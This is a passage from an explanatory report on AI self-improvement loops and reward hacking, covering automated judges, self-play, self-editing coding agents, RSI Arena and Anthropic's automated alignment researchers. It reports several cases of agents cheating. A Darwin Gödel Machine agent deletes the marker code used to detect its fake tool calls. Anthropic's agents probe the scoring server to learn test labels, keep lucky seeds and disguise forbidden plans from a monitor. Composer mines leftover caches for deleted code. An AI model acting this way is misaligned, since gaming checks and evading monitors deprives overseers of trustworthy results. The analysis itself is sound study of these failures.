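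The larger model reached 41 per cent on MATH after two rounds and 41.9 per cent after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3 per cent, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than collecting extra data once. But on APPS, the second round lowered the test score even though the training score kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the small set of problems, which would mean that a loop can run out of useful tasks even when its judge is reliable.

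Checking answers against a key also doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound. In preliminary experiments, the researchers gave the model the correct answers to hard problems and asked it to write solutions. This produced many more solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning.

### How judge errors build up

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. As with the hard coding problems earlier, the quality of what it keeps depends on how often the model is right. For 1,000 answers:

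| Model is right | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% of the time | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% of the time | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the agent's answers are correct, 90% of the accepted answers will be correct, but if only a tenth are correct, that share falls to 50%. Moving to harder tasks can therefore add many more wrong answers to the training data even if the judge stays the same.

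The effect over several rounds depends on the kind of error the judge makes. In the simple case where the judge's errors are random and each new version reproduces the kept answers in the same proportions, the loop corrects itself. A model that starts at 10 per cent correct rises to 50 per cent after one round, 90 after two and 98.8 after three.

Now suppose the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, such as code that catches every error and hides it, and rejects all the others. If this kind makes up 10 per cent of the wrong answers, the judge keeps 90 correct answers and 90 wrong ones in the first round, as before. But the next version's wrong answers are all of this kind, so the judge accepts 95 per cent of that version's answers although only half are correct. Another round lowers the correct share to 47 per cent, because the judge still rejects a tenth of the correct answers.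 J, the measure of signal quality from earlier, has fallen from 0.8 to −0.1 without any change to the judge.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and independent errors, requiring both judges to accept an answer would raise the correct share from 10 to 90 per cent in one round, but would also reject 19 per cent of the correct answers. If the second judge is the same model with a different prompt, it may accept the same wrong answers and help very little.

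### Models that judge their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model, based on Llama 2 70B, to write and score answers. They started with 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 model-written examples of judging. They had kept only the judging examples whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters did.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times, each time awarding up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO. The method dropped a pair only if the two averages were equal, so random variation in the scores could cause one of four equally good answers to be labeled better than another.

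The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 per cent before the self-scored rounds to 15.4 per cent after one round and 20.4 per cent after two. Yuan and colleagues report that it also became a better judge. But it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and they conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. This fits the filtering calculation, since a model that rarely solves a problem is often bad at recognising a correct solution.

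Despite its name, the loop also relied on other models. A separate Llama model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when training should stop. The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that GPT-4 shares with the model's own judging.

Such loops tend to level off after a few rounds, which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes to training that improves the model's answers but neglects its judging. The paper adds a step in which the model judges its own judgements and trains on the result. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and from 20.6 to 29.1 per cent on the harder Arena-Hard. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the loops' weakness in mathematics by having the model compare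 individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a simplified version of self-rewarding in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. If training fits this reward exactly, with a weight of 1, each round squares the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. A model that prefers one answer by 60 to 40 per cent moves to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96. This makes the model more reliable if the preferred answer is right, but confidently wrong if it is not, and the mistake cannot be detected from inside the loop.

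### Models that set their own tasks

Self-play gives a learner an endless supply of tasks at about its own level. Programs that learned chess and Go this way surpassed the best human players, partly because the rules determine exactly who has won. Absolute Zero (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies self-play to short computer programs.

One model both proposes tasks and solves them. As proposer, it writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. As solver, it must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The interpreter checks the answer, so no person has to supply tasks or solutions.

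The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets a task right in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. This discourages trivial and impossible tasks, and the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

The interpreter checks answers much more reliably than the model does, but it doesn't check whether the tasks are worth learning. If the solver gets a task right once in eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875, whether that success came from insight or a guess. A coding agent trained this way might become very good at predicting what contrived programs do and still file invoices under the wrong month. People therefore need to test it on the work they want it to do, using tasks the proposer did not write.

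### Shortcuts in generated coding tasks

Cursor generates coding tasks from real codebases. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. As the model began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run.

In the feature-deletion tasks mentioned at the start, an agent removes the code for one feature while keeping the rest of the codebase working, and Composer has to rebuild that feature. The original code shows that a solution exists, and nobody has to write a new test.

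But traces of the deleted code may remain. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party interface. A working programmer might reasonably do either, but in training, Composer is rewarded for finding traces of the answer when it was meant to practise writing the feature.

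A few faulty tasks can supply a large share of the reward. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks contain such traces and the agent solves all five, while it solves 20 per cent of the other 95. The faulty tasks then provide 5 of its 24 successes, or 21 per cent. If the other tasks become harder and the agent solves only 5 per cent of them, the faulty tasks' share rises to about half.

Cursor used monitoring agents to find these shortcuts but doesn't say how common they were. Developers could look for more by running the same tasks after removing caches, compiled files and version history. If success falls sharply on some tasks, the agent was probably relying on what was removed.

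### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own code while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature, which the parent writes into its own code. The new agent first attempts ten tasks, and stronger agents go on to larger sets. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's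 ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. It had learned to edit individual lines, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. The changes to the scaffold also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent.

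Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the winner's score, because some of the winner's success on the selection tasks is luck. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the best agent improved from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from inventing the results of tool calls, such as a test run that never happened. Their software put markers in the log of each real call, so a marker in the model's ordinary text meant that the model was imitating a call. One agent got a perfect score after two changes by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The false tool calls continued undetected. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more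 frequent when the agent could see the scoring functions. They had hidden the functions in this case, but the markers that the scoring relied on were still in code that the agent could edit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is also limited outside programming, because getting better at a task such as judging research papers, unlike getting better at coding, doesn't help an agent rewrite its own code. Its method for proposing improvements was fixed and written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up at Meta, puts the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes into one program, and the second agent can rewrite both itself and the first.

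The archive remains, with a fixed rule for choosing parents. An agent's weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

where m is the average of the three best scores. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.4 and has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker but less explored agent.

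The table gives median results from five runs on test tasks, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Task | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) | 0.307, Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.630, a reviewer agent built by people |
| Writing a reward function for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.348, the standard reward function |

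The starting score of zero on paper review is misleading because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format, so the test counted them all as wrong. In one run, an agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers was right 49 per cent of the time, so the useful gain is closer to 20 points than to 71. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots, and the hyperagents' advantage over it was not statistically significant. These results better support the conclusion that the hyperagents did about as well without that manual adaptation.

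Some of what the system learned about making improvements carried over to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took the change-proposing part from earlier runs, froze it and gave it 50 rounds to improve a fresh grading agent. The score reached 0.620. With the original change-proposing part, it usually stayed at zero, again because of a formatting failure. When both parts could keep changing for 200 rounds, a transferred start reached 0.640 and a fresh one 0.610, but the difference was not significant. The earlier experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

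Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the evaluator, task data and underlying model outside the code the agent could change. This blocks direct tampering with the score, but an agent can still learn to exploit weaknesses in the tasks.

### Where human effort is likely to help most

Suppose the coding agent makes 100,000 attempts at hard tasks and is right 10 per cent of the time. The judge from the filtering example would keep 9,000 correct attempts and 9,000 wrong ones. An expert who checks 20 an hour would need 900 hours to label all 18,000, and the next round would take just as long.

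Auditing a random sample of 300 accepted attempts takes 15 hours. If the audit reveals a fault that causes half of the false acceptances, and the team can repair it, the share of accepted attempts that are correct rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The repair also applies to later rounds. Expecting this much from one repair is optimistic but not absurd, since fixing the 18 worst suites in the study of leaky test suites described earlier removed about half of the leaked reward. Halving the number of correct answers that the judge rejects would raise the correct share only to 51 per cent.

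Writing criteria takes even less time because one set of instructions can govern every score, but poor wording can then distort them all. During one hyperagents run, a rewritten set of reviewing instructions led the agent to accept 94 per cent of papers, and its accuracy fell from 61 to 52 per cent. The agent wrote in its notes that phrases such as "critical yet fair" were to blame. People should therefore test new criteria on a small labelled set before the loop uses them.

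Criteria can also target a single mistake. If Composer 2.5 calls a nonexistent tool in a task with hundreds of calls, the error barely affects the reward. Cursor corrects it with a hint that lists the available tools, much as OpenClaw-RL corrects errors with hints taken from users' replies.

Human labels are most valuable where no reliable check exists. Yuan and colleagues, for example, needed human rankings to teach their model to judge. Once the judge works reasonably well, finding out why it fails usually helps more than labelling more outputs.

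How much a reviewer can catch by approving each new version depends on whether the loop changes code or weights. A reviewer could have spotted the deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine by reading a few lines of code. With a weight update, the reviewer can only test the new version's behaviour, and may miss a loss of safe behaviour that the tests don't cover.

For a loop with automatic checks, this suggests spending human time first on the criteria and tasks, then on regular audits of the judge, and having a person approve any change to the scaffold. That order is based on arithmetic and on separate experiments that did not give each kind of work the same number of hours. A team could test it by running copies of the same loop, using 40 hours of expert time differently on each, and having other experts judge the resulting agents.

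## Agents that train models: two experiments

In most of the loops described so far, people designed the training procedure, even when the system produced its own data. In two projects from 2026, agents designed the procedure. In the first, agents trained chatbots and people voted on the results. In the second, Anthropic's agents looked for better training methods, and the methods they found were scored on fixed tests.

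### Ten agents and one base model

In *RSI Arena* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to each turn the same base model into the best assistant they could. Each agent ran on a different frontier model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The base model, from NVIDIA, had 30 billion parameters and had never learned to end an answer. Over six days, each agent could use 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) and spend $300 on calls to its own underlying model. No person chose the data or wrote the training code. The agents knew that unseen tests and human voters would judge their models, but their instructions did not mention safety.

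The researchers compared each agent's model with NVIDIA's own assistant, which was built from the same base model. On 12 benchmarks where NVIDIA's assistant clearly beat the base model, they measured how much of the gap each agent's model closed. Astra's model closed a median of 76 per cent, and the other nine closed between 32 and 57 per cent.

The votes came from visitors to a research conference and from people online. Each voter asked a question, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and chose one, a tie, or "both are bad". The researchers removed unreliable votes and comparisons that used web search, which left 795 votes. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these votes into ratings, scaled so that a model rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the votes between them.

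Voters and benchmarks mostly agreed on which models were better, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. One exception was the model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 66.7 per cent on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, far above the reference's 21.7, but came eighth of ten with voters. It had learned to reason at length, and in 8.6 per cent of its responses the reasoning used up the space before an answer appeared. Computing time didn't predict the ratings. The Gemini 3.8 Flash agent stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions on the agent's own test, but voters preferred that model to two whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

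### Adjusting votes for style

The longer answer won 72 per cent of the decisive votes. Its share was 57 per cent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 per cent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Since more votes don't remove a bias of this kind, Huang and colleagues added style to the rating formula:

ln(odds that a person prefers A) = (rating of A − rating of B) × ln(10)/400 + γ × (style of A − style of B)

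Style here means the number of tokens, list items, headers and bold passages in an answer. For each of these, the formula divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, then scales the result by how much it usually varies. The fit estimates a separate weight γ for each count along with the ratings.

Suppose answer A has 300 tokens and answer B has 100, so the relative difference is 200/400 = 0.5. If the usual variation is also 0.5, this difference counts as 1. In the second round of voting the weight on length was 0.394, so if the two models were equally good and formatted their answers alike, the longer answer would win about 60 per cent of the time. That would appear as a 68-point lead in an unadjusted rating, but would be counted as an effect of length in the adjusted one.

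Without the adjustment, the reference led Astra's model by 1,182 to 1,161; the adjustment left them nearly level, with Astra's model ahead by 1,095 to 1,094. In a later round that compared newer versions directly, using the raw votes, the reference won 39 of 65 comparisons and Astra's model won 18.

But the formula doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If people vote against a short answer because it leaves out a step the user needed, the fit may attribute some of their votes to length. The formula can also correct too little, because the four counts don't measure flattering tone or false confidence, so their effects stay in the rating. The adjustment lowered the correlation between the models' median answer length and their ratings only from 0.78 to 0.72. The better agents may have trained their models to write fuller answers, but some of the length bias may also have remained.

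The weights are uncertain too. In the first round, the 95 per cent interval for length ran from −0.036 to 0.370, so length may have had no effect once formatting was taken into account. The padding test described earlier would measure the effect of length more cleanly.

The adjustment also applied only to the published ratings. The agents received the raw votes, so training a model to win votes rewarded long answers as much as before.

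### What happened after the agents saw the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model, including the other model's answers but not its name. It then had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model using this feedback and any other legitimate data. New voters compared the ten updated models with each other and with the unchanged reference.

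Ratings in each round average 1,000, so if all the models improved equally, their ratings would not change. Huang and colleagues therefore measured each model's gap to the reference. After the style adjustment, eight of the ten agents narrowed that gap, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. With that gain, a model that started 100 points behind would go from winning 36 per cent of votes against the reference to about 40 per cent.

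The table ranks the models by how much they gained. The last column is the score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so a lower score is safer.

| Agent | Use of the votes in training | Median answer (tokens) | Adjusted gap to reference | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated preferred answers | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
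| Step 5 Preview | Imitated preferred answers | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated preferred answers | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
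| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote corrected answers | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

All ten gaps depend on the same reference, so the eight successes are not independent of one another. The reference's rating had a 95 per cent interval of 990 to 1,200 in the first round, which it joined late, and 1,004 to 1,102 in the second. Together these intervals give a margin of roughly ±115 points on the change in its rating. If the first round overrated the reference by 30 points, every agent would appear to gain about 30 points without improving. Such an error would not affect comparisons between the agents, and DeepSeek's model clearly moved up among the ten, from last place to third.

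It is harder to say how much of that rise reflects better answers. The model's gap to the reference shrank by 305 points without the style adjustment and by 172 with it, so by the study's formula, style accounts for more than two fifths of the raw gain. Astra's model, whose answers became about 40 per cent shorter, fell 72 points further behind in the raw ratings but gained 6 after the adjustment. Step's model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length, so length can't explain all the improvements.

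### How the agents used their feedback

The study's appendices summarise the agents' own descriptions of their methods, which Huang and colleagues only partly checked. Four agents turned the votes into pairs for preference training, marking the answer people chose as the better one. Four others fine-tuned directly on the chosen answers. DeepSeek's agent repeated its winning examples 60 times in the training mix, and GLM's repeated its examples 40 times, so that a few hundred votes would have some influence among many thousands of other examples.

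Astra's agent was more selective. It used 170 of its 213 comparisons for training and kept the rest for testing. It wrote 76 corrected answers from the training set and used a KL penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version. On the 43 test comparisons, the agent judged the new model's answer better 20 times, worse 13 times and equal 10 times. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 15 per cent of the time.

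Some agents found real faults in the records, including incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. They also learned what voters liked. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training answers to produce longer replies. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions, although the agent's own measurement showed that the model predicted votes only about as well as length alone. Huang and colleagues found no sign that any agent tried to persuade voters or tamper with the voting.

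MiniMax's agent reports that it fine-tuned its model on the model's own answers to public chat prompts and math problems, and used none of its comparisons for training. It chose between versions by their accuracy in math. The model still gained 68 points, a larger gain than seven of the nine models whose agents used the votes.

### What the second stage cannot separate

MiniMax's result shows why the improvement is hard to attribute to the votes. In the second stage, every agent received feedback, three more days and more computing time. No agents received the extra time without the feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the feedback's effect, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The voters and questions also changed between the rounds, and each agent ran only once.

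Besides the votes, the comparison records also included full answers from other models, some of them better than the agent's own. An agent that copies those answers is learning from a stronger model as well as from people's choices. Separating these effects would take at least three more groups: one with only the extra time, one with the questions and answers but no votes, and one with the votes randomly shuffled. The shuffled group would serve the same purpose as the random rewards in the earlier training experiments.

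Low starting ratings probably also account for some of the gains. The three models furthest behind the reference gained 172, 98 and 60 points. They had the most room to improve, but their first-round ratings were also the most likely to have been lowered by chance, and such ratings tend to rise when measured again.

### Votes, benchmarks and safety moved separately

The agents' median benchmark progress, measured as a share of the gap to the reference, rose by only 2 points. Changes in benchmark progress had no clear relation to changes in human ratings (ρ = −0.19), but with only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could still exist. DeepSeek's model gained 172 rating points and 4 points of benchmark progress, while MiniMax's gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress.

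Much of MiniMax's loss came from formatting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, compared with 80 before. A person reading the answers might not mind. The model also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, with its StrongREJECT score rising from 2.6 to 24.5. Voters were unlikely to notice this change, since most of them asked for things like explanations and advice.

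The study does not establish what caused that increase, but the extra fine-tuning more likely weakened the model's refusals than training for human approval did, because the agent says it did not train on the votes. Nothing in the agent's tests would have caught weaker refusals. Three other models became noticeably safer on the same measure. DeepSeek's score fell from 12.2 to 1.2 even though its agent had added an instruction never to refuse a harmless request.

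### Anthropic's automated researchers

In RSI Arena, an agent had to wait for people to judge its work, but in an experiment by Anthropic, agents could request a score at any time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes this April 2026 experiment, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each agent could propose ideas, write code and run experiments, and it shared its findings with the others. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR) defined earlier.

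The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. OpenAI's 2023 methods had recovered little of the gap on this kind of task. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. If the supervisor were right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained with full supervision were right 90 per cent of the time, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 67 per cent accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 89 per cent.

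This does not show that the agents were four times as good at research. The people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and nine agents could try far more ideas than two people. Giving each agent a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, helped a lot. Without one, they settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached nearly three times the human result. A fixed workflow made the agents less effective because it made them start full training runs before they had tried an idea in a small test.

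One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction. Suppose the untrained student gives a 70 per cent chance that answer A is better, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on such comparisons, Bayes' rule still gives A a 61 per cent chance. If the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, A's chance falls to 37 per cent. The student trains on these revised probabilities, and the method then uses its new predictions to re-estimate when the supervisor is reliable.

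### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to checking mathematics and code. They allowed changes to the training settings but not to the methods. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code.

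Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's post describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one described above, which scored 0.78. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* said that the results "vanished in production", but that conclusion is too broad because Anthropic tested only one method, which was not the best.

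The method failed on the production data, where the model had only slight preferences between the two answers. If the model gives A a 52 per cent chance and a supervisor who is right 60 per cent of the time chooses B, the revised label still favours B by 58 to 42, so the method changes almost nothing. Wen and colleagues think a better way of eliciting the model's preferences might have helped.

### How the agents cheated

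The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. They also learned to sort programs by which model had written them, because some models produced more correct code than others.

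The agents also exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its prediction for one test example, resubmit, and see whether the PGR rose. With 1,000 test examples and a 30-point gap between the supervisor and full supervision, one more correct answer raises the PGR by about 0.003, which is enough to reveal the true label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

They also trained the same method with many random seeds (different starting points for the random choices in training) and kept the luckiest result. If the scores of equally good runs have a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of ten will be about 0.05 too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 0.075. In an extreme case, an agent used the luckiest model to train the next generation and repeated the process.

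None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Since the agents could query the test set without limit, the results on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97 result.

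### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic released a larger study with better safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

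Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Each benchmark showed what share of the gap to a perfect result the method closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40 per cent, whereas the ordinary average would be 57. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by doing well only on the easiest test.

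The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test examples. Before each run, a monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agents had to describe each method in writing before they saw its result, so they could not invent a rationale afterwards.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, a tool in which one model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the second model's worst behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

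Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these failures. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20 per cent. The agents' figure uses the best of more than 150 attempts in each run, whereas the human figure is an average across proposals. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20 per cent. The researchers also could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, while the agents spent most of their time doing so.

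The study's capability check also missed a drop in instruction-following scores. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent interval on a general test fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 questions, each interval extends about 6 or 7 points either way, so a model could lose more than 10 points and still pass. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The training probably made the models worse at following instructions.

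The monitor found less cheating than in April. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One of the 39 reached the top three for its task, but none became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning, so it may have missed cheating that the reasoning didn't reveal.

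Anthropic also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, whereas Petri was an independent test in the main experiments. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well the agent's version did.

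### A human vote and a fixed metric as targets

Agents exploited both kinds of target by finding something simple that predicted the score. In RSI Arena it was the length of an answer, and in Anthropic's April study it was the most common solution to a mathematics problem. Anthropic's agents found more ways to cheat, but this doesn't show that people are harder to fool, because Anthropic's agents could submit as often as they liked, whereas the agents in RSI Arena received one batch of votes and could not test new answers on voters during training. With hourly votes, an agent could have tested different tones or resubmitted a model until it got a lucky result.

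The two targets also differ in how small an improvement they can detect. A gain of 28 rating points means people would choose the new version over the old one about 54 per cent of the time. By the earlier calculation, a team needs around 625 votes for a difference that small to be two standard errors above zero. The second stage of RSI Arena had 1,096 usable votes in total for eleven models. An automated test can score thousands of answers in minutes, so an agent can try an idea, see a small gain and build on it.

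That speed helps only if the test measures the right thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on three case studies at Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents optimise often fail to capture the intent of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled code submissions, which often misled the researchers who read them. In RSI Arena, by contrast, people noticed unfinished answers and needless refusals without being told to look for them. But neither the voters nor MiniMax's tests detected that its model had become more willing to help with harmful requests, and Anthropic's capability check did not catch the loss of instruction-following.

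Some research goals have no reliable metric. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that this is true of much alignment research, and that automating that research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid this danger. If an agent instead had to argue that a new model was safe to release, people would have to judge the argument. They could make only a few such judgements, as in RSI Arena, and they might approve an argument containing a mistake they lacked the expertise to see.

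## Reward hacking: when the score rises and the intended result does not

The working definition of reward hacking used so far, raising the proxy reward by means that do not serve the intended goal, requires someone to judge the means. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid that judgement by comparing policies on two scores. Let J(proxy) be the average total reward a policy earns under the proxy, and J(true) the average under a reward that captures the intended goal exactly. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, π and π′, for which

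J(proxy) is lower for π than for π′, and J(true) is higher for π than for π′

Moving from π to π′ would then increase the proxy reward but reduce the true reward. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

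That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90 per cent of the time. The attic policy earns 1 proxy point and is worth 1 to the owner, whereas the second policy earns an average of 0.9 proxy points and is worth an average of 1.9 to the owner.

### What the theorem rules out

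Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy can be hacked. If the set of policies includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The argument is easiest to see for policies that can pick one course of action at the start and keep to it. Suppose a mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same value as some mixture under the proxy, say λ = 0.4, and as some mixture under the true reward, say λ = 0.6. A mixture with λ = 0.5 then beats that policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. Such reversals are impossible only if the two values of λ are equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

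A language model chooses each word according to probabilities that training adjusts in small steps. So if a developer leaves something that matters out of the reward, there is no guarantee that every gain in the score is harmless. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't provide that guarantee either, because the theorem also applies to them.

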